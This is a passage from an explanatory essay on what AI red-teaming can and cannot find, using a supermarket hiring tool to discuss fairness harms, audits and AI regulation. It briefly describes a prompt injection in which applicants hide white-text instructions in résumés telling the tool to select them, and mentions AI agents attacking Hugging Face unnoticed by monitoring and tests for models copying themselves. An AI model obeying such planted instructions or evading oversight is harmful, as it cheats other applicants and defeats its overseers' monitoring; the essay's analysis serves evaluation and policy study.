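Friedler and colleagues also set out the conditions under which they think red-teaming works. They based these on interviews, earlier research and their observation of the DEF CON contest, so the conditions are informed judgements rather than experimental results.

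| Red-teaming works when | Red-teaming doesn't work when |
|---|---|
| The flaws are well defined, so everyone can agree that the team has found one | The outcome is complex or contested, as with "fairness" |
| Outside groups have access to the system and can learn what the team found | The process and the system are closed to outsiders |
| It is part of a broader assessment | People treat it as a seal of approval |
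| The people responsible have plans and money for dealing with the results | Nobody has the plans, money or commitment to act |

The last three rows concern how an organisation runs the exercise. A company could meet those conditions by admitting outsiders, adding other methods and setting aside money for repairs. The first row concerns the harm itself, and a bigger budget won't make people agree about what is fair.

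That row also combines two problems. People may disagree about whether something is a failure, or they may be unable to see the failure in any one interaction. When a chatbot at DEF CON ranked doctors above other professions, everyone could read the reply, but the judges disagreed about it. With the supermarket, anyone can calculate the selection rates, and people might well agree that the gap is unacceptable, but it doesn't appear in any single decision. A better definition of fairness would help the judges assess the chatbot's reply, but it wouldn't make the supermarket's gap visible.

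The conditions may also be in tension with one aim of red-teaming, because Friedler and colleagues want well-defined flaws but also value red-teaming as a way to discover "unknown unknowns". The two aims are compatible if the organisers agree beforehand on what counts as damage and let the testers choose how to cause it. Testers can then find new routes to a failure that everyone already recognises, such as obtaining a card number by asking for a poem, but they are less likely to discover a kind of harm that nobody had thought of as harm.

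### Kinds of harm without a bad reply

Friedler and colleagues call many worries about AI sociotechnical, meaning that the harm arises from a technology together with the people and institutions using it. Some of these harms lie in how groups share the benefits, errors or burdens (distributional harms), and others lie in institutions, markets or power relations (structural harms). The two kinds often overlap.

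In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) sort effects by how directly they result from the software. First-order effects are the system's immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term results of using it, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. Most red-teaming deals with first-order effects.

Unequal results across groups can be hard to see even when every output can be inspected. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which language models assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English. If a model suggests that one speaker might work as a cook, a reader would see nothing wrong until they saw what it suggested to hundreds of other people. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues think red-teaming tends to neglect this kind of harm because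 it inherited from security the idea that a threat is a hostile person.

The difficulty with contested notions such as fairness is choosing a standard. One view of fair hiring is that two applicants with the same qualifications should get the same answer. Another is that an employer shouldn't use a rule that puts one group at a large disadvantage unless the job requires it. US employment law has long included both ideas, but the government is now retreating from the second. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A red team can show what a hiring tool does, but not which standard of fairness the tool should meet.

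Gradual effects on users take longer to appear than a normal test lasts. A customer might let the bookshop's chatbot choose every book she reads for three years. Even if each recommendation is good, she may stop browsing and trusting her own taste. Schwartz and colleagues list such over-reliance among the risks that standard test tasks rarely reveal. Ranjit Singh, who co-wrote the 2023 brief, makes a similar point in Siegel Family Endowment's *Ranjit Singh reflects on the possibilities and limits of red-teaming*. He says red-teaming evaluates a system at particular moments, while people experience harm over a long period as the system becomes part of their lives.

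A system that passes every test can still cause job losses. If the bookshop's chatbot answers customers so well that the shop dismisses two of its four assistants, a red team's favourable report may even have encouraged the decision. Prompting a chatbot cannot establish how many people it will put out of work. Schwartz and colleagues assign questions about changes in employment to programme evaluation, which studies what a technology or policy does in use.

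Concentration of power also depends on facts outside the conversation. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, report that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from one supplier, Workday. Even if the true share is lower, an odd preference in such software matters far more than the same preference in one manager. An applicant whom one manager dislikes can apply elsewhere, but she may meet the same software at the next ten employers. A red team that tests the software for one employer might find the preference but would miss that applicants rejected because of it may have nowhere else to apply.

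Preparing and cleaning up data can harm the people who do it, and a better product can hide that harm. As Gillespie and colleagues note, some social media moderators have sued their employers over the psychological harm of the work, and people who label data for AI systems can face similar difficulties. A chatbot's polite refusal may depend on someone having read thousands of vile messages. Chatbot users also don't see the electricity and water that data centres use. One reply uses very little, and the damage depends on how many replies people request and where the power comes from.

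Finally, a system can do harm while working as its designers intended. Singh has studied India's national identity system, which recognises people by their biometric data. Many government services now use it, and he told the Siegel Family Endowment that access to basic rights can therefore depend on access to one's ID. Even if the software identified everyone correctly, people without an ID could be worse off than before the government introduced it. As an example of how to study such harm, Singh points to Virginia Eubanks's work on automated welfare services in the United States, which involved talking to people who live with these systems. He says such research falls outside red-teaming, though in current debates red-teaming can seem like the only "legitimate" way to evaluate generative AI.

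### A gap of 100 applicants

The supermarket shows how much an investigator can learn from different kinds of test. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is

0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67.

Under the four-fifths rule in US hiring regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have to select at least 240 women to meet that standard. The rule appears to be part of the guidelines that the EEOC wants to withdraw, but anyone could still calculate the ratio without it.

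The ratio means little in a small sample. A tool that selected three of ten men and two of ten women would also have a ratio of 0.67, and one different decision could remove the gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a million times if the tool selected both groups at the same rate.

A red team that read the decisions individually would probably find nothing wrong. The tool rejected 700 men and 800 women, and it might give a plausible reason for each rejection. The obvious next step is a paired test, in which the testers submit two applications that are identical except for a name or other sign of the applicant's group.

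Gao and colleagues used this method on 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs per model. They asked each model whether to invite a candidate to a telephone interview, and changed only whether the name sounded Black or white. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference.

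Even this kind of bias was almost invisible in individual cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of the pairs. In 953 pairs it invited only the candidate with the white-sounding name, and in 443 it invited only the one with the Black-sounding name. A tester who found one of those 443 pairs would have reported a bias in the wrong direction. Paired tests can catch a tool that reacts to names, but it may take thousands of them.

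The result also depends on which output the testers measure. Ten of the 12 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender were more likely to invite women than men to interview. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them fairly old, to estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. In every combination of model and recruiter role, the male versions got estimates that were higher on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, although an individual résumé could go either way. The versions also differed in wording, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. The name, title and pronouns alone explained about a third to three-fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable. A tool could therefore favour women for interviews while suggesting that the employer pay them less.

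Small gaps like these need careful interpretation. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) warns that models' answers are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and cites an audit in which ties and a preference for a particular position in the order rivalled the demographic effects the testers wanted to measure. Gao and colleagues avoided the ordering problem by showing the model one candidate at a time, but they used the same wording throughout and acknowledge that different prompts could change the result.

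Now suppose the supermarket's tool ignores names and sex. It has learned to reject anyone with a break in their work record and to select half of everyone else. More of the women than the men have taken time off to look after children or parents.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With an unbroken work record | 600 | 400 |
| Selected from those with an unbroken record | 300 | 200 |
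| Selected from those with a break | 0 | 0 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% |

Changing the name on an application would not change this tool's output, because the work record would stay the same. Even 24,024 pairs of applications would show no gap, and the testers might conclude that the tool was fair.

A good red team could still discover the rule. If a tester added an 18-month break to a successful application and the tool then rejected it, she would have found something worth reporting, but she would have to think of varying that detail. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an internal recruiting tool at Amazon that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". A tester would have caught this by removing the word from otherwise identical résumés, but not by changing only the applicants' names.

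The tester also couldn't tell from the tool's decisions how much harm the rule does, because that depends on the applicants as well as the tool. She also needs to know that 600 of the men but only 400 of the women have unbroken records. If those numbers were equal, the same rule would produce no gap between men and women.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built a dataset for separating the possible causes of such a gap. They used US population statistics to create about 60,800 artificial résumés in which education, experience, names and addresses go together roughly as they do in real life. Swapping names at random can break those connections. They then split the total effect of belonging to a group into three parts:

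total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

Qualifications here mean education and work experience, while the proxies are names and addresses, which can reveal someone's group but have little to do with ability. The distinction matters because US law lets an employer defend a gap that comes from a genuine requirement of the job. Work experience accounts for the supermarket's entire gap, so the gap would look defensible at first, but the company would still have to justify requiring an unbroken work record for stacking shelves. Yu and colleagues accept that other people might divide qualifications from proxies differently, so the calculation can't replace that justification.

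A problem may also not show up in data on applicants. Suppose the supermarket's advertisement discourages women, so only 500 apply, and a better tool selects 150 of them. The women's selection rate is now 30%, the same as the men's, so the ratio is 1.0. But the supermarket interviews half as many women as men. Noticing the problem would require knowing how many women nearby were qualified and looking for work.

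Some of the relevant data may become scarcer. The Trump administration wants to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report their workforce demographics to the EEOC each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). These reports cover employees and not rejected applicants, so they couldn't reveal the supermarket's selection rates. But they could show that a company employed surprisingly few women and give someone a reason to ask for more data.

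Finding the gap doesn't show who should get a remedy. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, 100 more of them would have had interviews, but nobody can say which 100 of the 800 it rejected. Singh says that people harmed by algorithmic systems often have trouble proving it, and that many courts reject claims they consider speculative. A group claim may have a better chance. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling lets the claims continue but doesn't decide whether they are true.

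### A wider kind of red team

One reply to Friedler and colleagues is that their argument concerns a narrow version of red-teaming. If red teams usually look only for bad outputs, perhaps they should do more. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta develop this idea in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). They want managers, lawyers, ethicists and subject-matter experts to join engineers in questioning an organisation's incentives as well as its software. The questioning would centre on whether the system serves the interests of the people concerned and whether it could work against them.

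At the micro level, a red team tests the model by looking for the limits of its abilities, producing unusual cases and trying to discover risks before the public does. This is close to what most companies already do, though Majumdar and colleagues also want testers to ask how different communities experience the model and what they consider harmful.

The macro level covers the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. The table applies the proposal to the supermarket's hiring tool.

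| Stage | What the red team might ask |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does the supermarket need AI to choose applicants, and whom might it disadvantage? |
| Design | Will managers follow the tool's choices without thinking, and can an applicant challenge them? |
| Data | Do the records of past hiring reflect old prejudices or leave some groups out? |
| Development | Has training taught the tool to reward unbroken work records? |
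| Deployment | Do real applicants and managers behave as the designers expected? |
| Maintenance | Are the selection rates for men and women moving apart? |
| Retirement | What happens to the applicants' data, and will old scores influence the next tool? |

Majumdar and colleagues make six recommendations for connecting the two levels with each other and with the outside world:

1. Study how people, AI agents and their surroundings affect one another, because a harm may appear only when they interact.
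2. Combine red-teaming with other kinds of testing, and examine long-term effects such as changes in the workforce.
3. Set up shared channels for reporting flaws, with standard forms and protection for researchers who act in good faith.
4. Use what the team learns about the whole system to choose tests for the model, and use the model's failures to reassess the system.
5. Write threat models for risks that emerge from combinations of parts, especially several agents working together.
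6. Keep watching for changes in behaviour after release.

The fourth recommendation would help the supermarket. A tester might discover that a break in employment leads to rejection, and her colleagues could then check how many men and women have such breaks. Or someone might notice the gap in selection rates first and ask the testers to find the cause.

The proposal by Majumdar and colleagues answers part of the argument well. They want organisations to track measures of fairness after release, and a team that did so would find the ratio of 0.67. A team that questioned the project at the start might persuade the supermarket not to use the tool, which prompting could not do. The proposal also lists workforce changes among the effects a red team should consider, so the team would consider job losses too.

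However, they don't report a trial of the complete process, so their paper doesn't show whether it finds more harm than existing methods. They acknowledge that it would take organisational changes and new tools, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI. They also don't claim that it would be enough. They call red-teaming "only a small part" of the tools that organisations should use, so they largely agree with Friedler and colleagues' conclusion.

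### Is it still red-teaming?

Much of the wider practice resembles an impact assessment, a structured study of whom a system will affect and how, ideally before anyone deploys it. An impact assessment should ask whether the supermarket needs the tool and whom it might disadvantage. Comparing selection rates every month is ordinary monitoring, which a statistician could do without imitating anyone or challenging anything.

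If the wider practice adds anything, it must come from the features that made red teams useful. A red team's job is to show that its own side is wrong. It searches for problems instead of working through a form, and where possible it demonstrates failures instead of only predicting them. The US Navy's submarine team of the 1970s had these features and also reported to someone outside the programme it criticised.

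The red team that Majumdar and colleagues describe still challenges assumptions from the beginning, and they cite the practice of assigning someone to argue against a consensus. But they reject the idea that red-teaming is strictly adversarial, and describe a collaborative process that encourages people to discuss mistakes without blame. Employees may give better information this way, since they have little reason to help someone trying to embarrass them. But collaboration also makes the exercise harder to distinguish from any well-run project review, and a team that values it may be reluctant to tell colleagues to abandon the project.

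A more distinctive version would keep the adversarial search but apply it to groups of decisions. The supermarket could give a red team last year's 2,000 applications and ask it to find the applicants the tool treats worst. The team might discover that women over 50 with part-time experience almost never get interviews. It could then change one rule at a time until the gap disappeared, to show what caused it. An impact assessment might have predicted the risk to older women, but it wouldn't necessarily have included this search.

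The search would have its own dangers. If no real gaps exist, a team that compares 100 groups using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance will still find about five apparent gaps by chance. The team would need to check each finding against a new set of applicants before anyone acted on it. The supermarket would also have to collect sensitive information about applicants and let the team use it.

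The adversarial element helps less with decisions about the future of a business. The supermarket's managers may already know that the tool will replace recruiters, and may be buying it for that reason. A red team can make them state this openly, but it has no hidden failure to uncover. A team that the managers appoint and pay is also badly placed to settle a disagreement between people who save money and people who lose their jobs. Majumdar and colleagues say organisations needn't address every risk that a red team identifies, which is sensible for minor flaws but leaves the managers free to ignore the job losses.

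An employer's red team also can't examine a whole market. It could follow every stage of the supermarket's project and still not learn that the same software had rejected an applicant at ten other companies. The supplier might have records of those rejections, and a regulator might be able to demand them, but renaming the supermarket's investigation wouldn't give its team access to them.

Red-teaming in this wider sense is more than a renamed impact assessment when the team has an adversarial assignment, real evidence to search and someone independent to report to. Without those features, calling the work red-teaming adds little and may mislead customers who take "red-teamed" to mean that somebody tried hard to break the product.

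### Out of reach, or only harder to find

The argument's second step, that some harms involve no recognisable failure, holds without qualification for fewer harms than it might seem. Tests of a system's behaviour can't by themselves reveal job losses, concentration of power, pollution or harm to data workers, because someone could know every output the model would ever produce and still not know who had lost a job or labelled the training data. The same is true of much of the harm from systems that work as intended, such as when a service excludes people who have no ID.

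Red-teaming can often find unequal treatment, though less easily than harms visible in a single output. Paired tests can reveal that names directly affect the results, provided testers run enough of them and compare the totals. They can also reveal a rule about work records if someone thinks to vary the records. But they can't measure the size of the resulting gap among real applicants.

Red-teaming can only partly detect gradual effects. A red team could hold a conversation over many weeks, or have an AI model play a lonely user, and see whether the chatbot encouraged dependence, but it wouldn't learn much about what happens to an actual person. To find that out, Schwartz and colleagues recommend field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system repeatedly over days or weeks while researchers observe how they adapt. They suggest combining it with red-teaming, which can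 identify possible failures for researchers to look for in regular use. But they caution that even results from thousands of people don't automatically reveal effects on democracy, education or the economy.

When people disagree about what counts as harm, a red team can give them examples to argue about. A reply that ranks doctors above other people may help a company see that its policy is vague. Further testing will produce more examples, but someone still has to choose the policy and be able to defend it to those who disagree.

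Few people would claim outright that red-teaming can do all this. But Friedler and colleagues wrote their brief because people were increasingly promoting it as a way to address worries about AI as different as discrimination and disinformation. A buyer who hears that experts spent six months attacking a hiring tool could easily assume that someone also compared its selection rates. Friedler and colleagues recommend that organisers say explicitly what an exercise can't assess, which would prevent this misunderstanding with little effort.

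Red-teaming is still useful, because it can find flaws that other methods miss. Suppose five applicants hide an instruction in their résumés, in white text on a white background, telling the supermarket's tool to select them. The selection rates for men and women will hardly change, so an analyst who studied only those rates would probably never notice. A competent red team might find the weakness in an afternoon.

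## What laws require, and what other tools can do

A supermarket that buys a hiring tool probably has no legal duty to red-team it. Most public rules on red-teaming apply to the companies that train the most powerful AI models, and deal mainly with large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber attacks. The rules also differ a lot in what happens after a bad result.

### The 2023 US order and its successor

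In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, whose definition of red-teaming people still quote. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the order as "now defunct" in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

Much of the order was addressed to government departments. Feffer and colleagues note that it told the Commerce Department and other agencies to write guidelines to help developers conduct red-teaming tests. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the official text from the U.S. Government Publishing Office, gave developers a narrower duty. Companies training models with more than a certain amount of computing power had to report the results of their red-team tests to the federal government. Until the guidelines were ready, they had to report the results of any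 tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

The government would see these results, but the public had no right to them. The order set no pass mark and gave officials no new power to stop a release, so a company whose model failed every test could comply by reporting the results. Before the guidelines appeared, a company that had never tested for these dangers seems to have had no results to report.

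In June 2026 Trump signed an order with a similar aim, under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. A draft had proposed 90 days, but the signing was delayed after industry objected, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. As Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains, the arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. But the government evidently has other ways to intervene, since it cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's launch.

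### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required adversarial testing since 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" (*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must also assess and reduce the risks they find.

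The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to cover serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread on a large scale. Developers must describe any "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)" in their paperwork, as quoted in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm CMS. On that wording, a developer could have its own employees do all the testing.

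The European Commission published a more detailed code of practice in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and they normally have to bring in independent evaluators. They send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, but the public may get only a summary.

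As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, signatories must decide whether the risks are acceptable before they continue with development or release. They set their own criteria, although the AI Office can challenge the result. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show that it meets the duty in another way.

A developer breaks the law if it hides or fails to deal with a risk found in testing, but a bad test result alone is not a violation. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can also fine companies that give it misleading information or refuse it access to a model, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission has had the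 power to fine these developers only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power.

The supermarket's supplier has longer to prepare. The Act classes AI used in hiring as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, testing and human oversight. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an EU amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment did not roll back any rules already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The EU already requires tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but most of the rules that would apply to a biased hiring tool are still a year away.

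### What US states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train very large models, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and state the extent to which outsiders took part.

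California's law leaves the method of testing to the company, but the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published plan. A promise in that plan to red-team every model is therefore legally binding, which could tempt developers to promise less. The law doesn't let the state block a release because of bad test results, though developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

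Texas rewards red-teaming but doesn't require it. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, prohibits several intentional uses of AI, including unlawful discrimination. A company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, can use that discovery as a defence. This gives companies a reason to look for problems they might otherwise avoid finding. But under the Act, unequal results alone don't prove an intent to discriminate, so the supermarket's ratio of 0.67 would not establish a violation, even though it is the best evidence of the harm.

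### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, each company is to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and make sure they don't break into systems unexpectedly. Second, an internal team is to check that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator is to check it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

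None of these layers explicitly includes red-teaming, although an evaluator could hardly establish that a safeguard works without trying to defeat it. The accord also creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reduced the terms to three instructions, ending with "police yourselves".

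The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By then they also "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

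It is a little odd that the companies can hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, since an auditor needs criteria. The companies will also write those standards themselves. An auditor hired early could help to improve the standards, but would then be checking its own advice. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out. If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the board committee is supposed to act, but the accord gives the government no penalty to impose if the committee doesn't.

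### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre means precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer, such as a guard glancing at bags without opening them. Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red-teaming as an answer to every AI risk comes close to security theatre. They ask whether the practice is concrete enough to base regulation on or only "the stuff of vibes".

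If a law orders developers to red-team without specifying how, they can choose which harms to test for, who does the testing and how long it lasts, then truthfully announce that they have complied. Officials feel they have dealt with the problem, and customers hear that experts tested the product. If that reassurance makes officials and customers less willing to demand other checks, the law could leave people worse off than no law.

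The 2023 order left most of the important choices open. Feffer and colleagues point out that its definition didn't settle which problems red-teaming could be expected to catch, who besides developers should take part, how participants should report their findings, or whether red-teaming was enough. The order did tell agencies to write guidelines that might have answered some of these questions. The exercises Feffer and colleagues studied also support their criticism, because none led a company to withhold its model.

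The evidence from Feffer and colleagues has limits. All six exercises were voluntary, so they show what organisations did when no regulator could set the terms, which is partly an argument for a legal duty to red-team. Feffer and colleagues also didn't measure whether red-teaming made officials less demanding, or whether people suffered more harm as a result. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they object to presenting it as a cure for everything.

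The first argument for an imperfect duty is that requiring companies to test every major model would give skilled testers steady work and a reason to stay in the field. This could matter, because Gray Swan's chief executive thinks the number of people able and willing to attack AI agents is falling. The duty would also meet little opposition in principle. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues in which 98% of respondents agreed that companies building the most advanced AI should commission outside red teams before deployment. However, that proposal is easy to agree with because it leaves the expensive details open.

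A legal duty can also create records for investigators to use. Suppose a developer's testers find in March that its model helps with a cyberattack once in every 50 attempts, and in September a criminal uses the model for such an attack. If the law required the developer to document its tests, investigators can ask for the March results and find out what the company did about them. Without that duty, the results might never have existed, or an employee might have mentioned them only in a meeting. However, a company that expects investigators to read its records may avoid the tests most likely to embarrass it, although a defence like the one in Texas reduces that temptation.

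Even a weak rule can give officials some leverage. After the June order, the law firm Skadden advised companies to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026)), although no company has to grant it. An authority that already receives test reports can also more easily ask for more detail the following year than one that receives none.

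Whether a duty is theatre depends mostly on what can happen after a bad result. The 2023 order is open to that criticism because a company could comply by reporting a failure. The accord is even more open to it, at least until someone publishes an audit or a company delays a release because of one. The criticism is less convincing against Article 55, which comes with mandatory records, access for officials and large fines. But even good enforcement of Article 55 wouldn't reveal how many women the supermarket interviews.

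### What the other tools can find, and what they can force

People who want to know about such harms have other tools. The table compares what each can reveal with what it can compel.

| Tool | What it can reveal | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Ways to make a system fail | Nothing by itself |
| Impact assessment | Who might be harmed, before anyone uses the system | Usually written answers and a notice to an authority |
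| Audit with population data | Differences between groups in real decisions | Often publication, and changes if a law sets a limit |
| Field study | What happens to people who use a system over time | Nothing by itself |
| Incident reporting | Harm or near misses that someone noticed | A report, and sometimes an investigation |
| Public consultation | Objections, including to having the system at all | Usually only a chance to comment |
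| Liability and redress | Harm that a claimant can prove | Payment, and sometimes a change in practice |
| Prohibition | Nothing new, since lawmakers have already judged the harm | Withdrawal of a product, and fines |

#### Impact assessments and audits

Article 27 of the AI Act will require certain users of high-risk systems to carry out an impact assessment, describing whom a system is likely to affect, how it could harm those people, who will supervise it, and what the user will do if something goes wrong. The user must then notify a national authority. A welfare office that did this assessment properly could notice that people without an ID would lose access to a service.

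This duty belongs to the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027. It will apply mainly to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so an ordinary supermarket won't need to do an assessment. Users carry out the assessment themselves, and the article sets no level of harm at which they must abandon the system. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office will produce a questionnaire to simplify the work, and users may refer to parts of their existing data-protection assessment. This avoids duplication, but it could make it easier to complete an assessment without thinking much about the people affected.

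An audit with population data examines a system's effects on real people. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule requiring such audits. Employers who use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent audit each year and publish each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For the supermarket's tool, that ratio would be 0.67.

But the city's law doesn't require employers to do anything about a bad ratio, and it relies heavily on them to decide whether it applies to their software. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024 and found only 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might not use such software, or might have decided that its managers didn't rely on it enough for the law to apply.

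Audits also depend on access to real applicants' records. The Commission's power to demand access to a general-purpose model doesn't help, because the supermarket holds those records. Privacy law may even prevent the supermarket from collecting what an auditor needs. The European Union's 2026 regulation loosens that restriction by letting more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. But the article granting this permission states that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

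#### Field studies

A field study can reveal effects that neither an AI tool's users nor its developer expected. In 2025 METR, an evaluation group, asked 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Neither a test of the model alone nor a survey of its users would have revealed the slowdown. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so 19% isn't a reliable current estimate.

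Schwartz and colleagues, who recommend field testing alongside red-teaming, also want evaluators to work out beforehand what might happen without the AI. METR could do this by assigning AI at random, but it would be much harder to test whether three years of chatbot recommendations spoil people's taste in books. The study would take years, during which the product would change and some readers would drop out. No one has to act on the results either, unless a regulator or court uses them.

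#### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). In the United States, the White House task force told AI companies in October 2026 to report incidents too (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

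Such reports can also lead to new precautions. Mascellino notes that the accord's language about models that hack unexpectedly came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents. Those disclosures may have influenced what the companies later promised to monitor.

Reporting leaves out incidents that nobody notices. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and the woman whom the supermarket's tool rejected has no incident to report. A company that does notice an incident may have reasons to call it minor. Report totals are therefore hard to interpret. A company with 20 reports may be more dangerous than one with two, or it may watch its models more carefully and be more honest.

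#### Public consultation

Consultation lets people object before anyone builds or buys a system. Residents could argue, for example, that their council shouldn't replace its telephone helpline with a chatbot. Schwartz and colleagues describe a procedure from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, for identifying the groups a system is most likely to harm and then deciding how closely to involve them.

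Consultation can also favour those with the time and money to respond. When the EU amended the AI Act, it relied partly on comments from interested parties. According to the regulation's preamble, they had shown that more measures were needed to help with compliance and that a strict duty to ensure staff understood AI would not suit every company. The EU softened that duty. The complaint may have been fair, particularly for small firms, but companies that must follow a rule have a reason to comment on it, while a job applicant may not know it exists.

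#### Liability and redress

A successful legal claim can force a company to compensate somebody, which the other tools rarely do directly. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused him the discount. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told customers, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

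Moffatt had asked an ordinary question and believed the answer. His case was unusually simple because he had a screenshot of the conversation and could work out what the mistake had cost him. The rejected job applicant has no such record and can't work out her loss. She may need to join a group claim like the one against Workday, and lawyers may need years to obtain the data that would show whether the software treated her group unfairly. Some people will give up before then, and a company may find it cheaper to pay the few who persist than to fix the product.

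#### Outright bans

Lawmakers can also ban some products outright. The European Union's 2026 regulation bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Under the AI Act, companies that break such a ban risk fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum fine for breaking the duty to test a general-purpose model.

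A developer can break the ban by selling a system intended for this purpose, such as a "nudification" app. It can also break the ban by selling a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that comes to light. This second rule doesn't cover a system that users would have to modify significantly before it produced the images.

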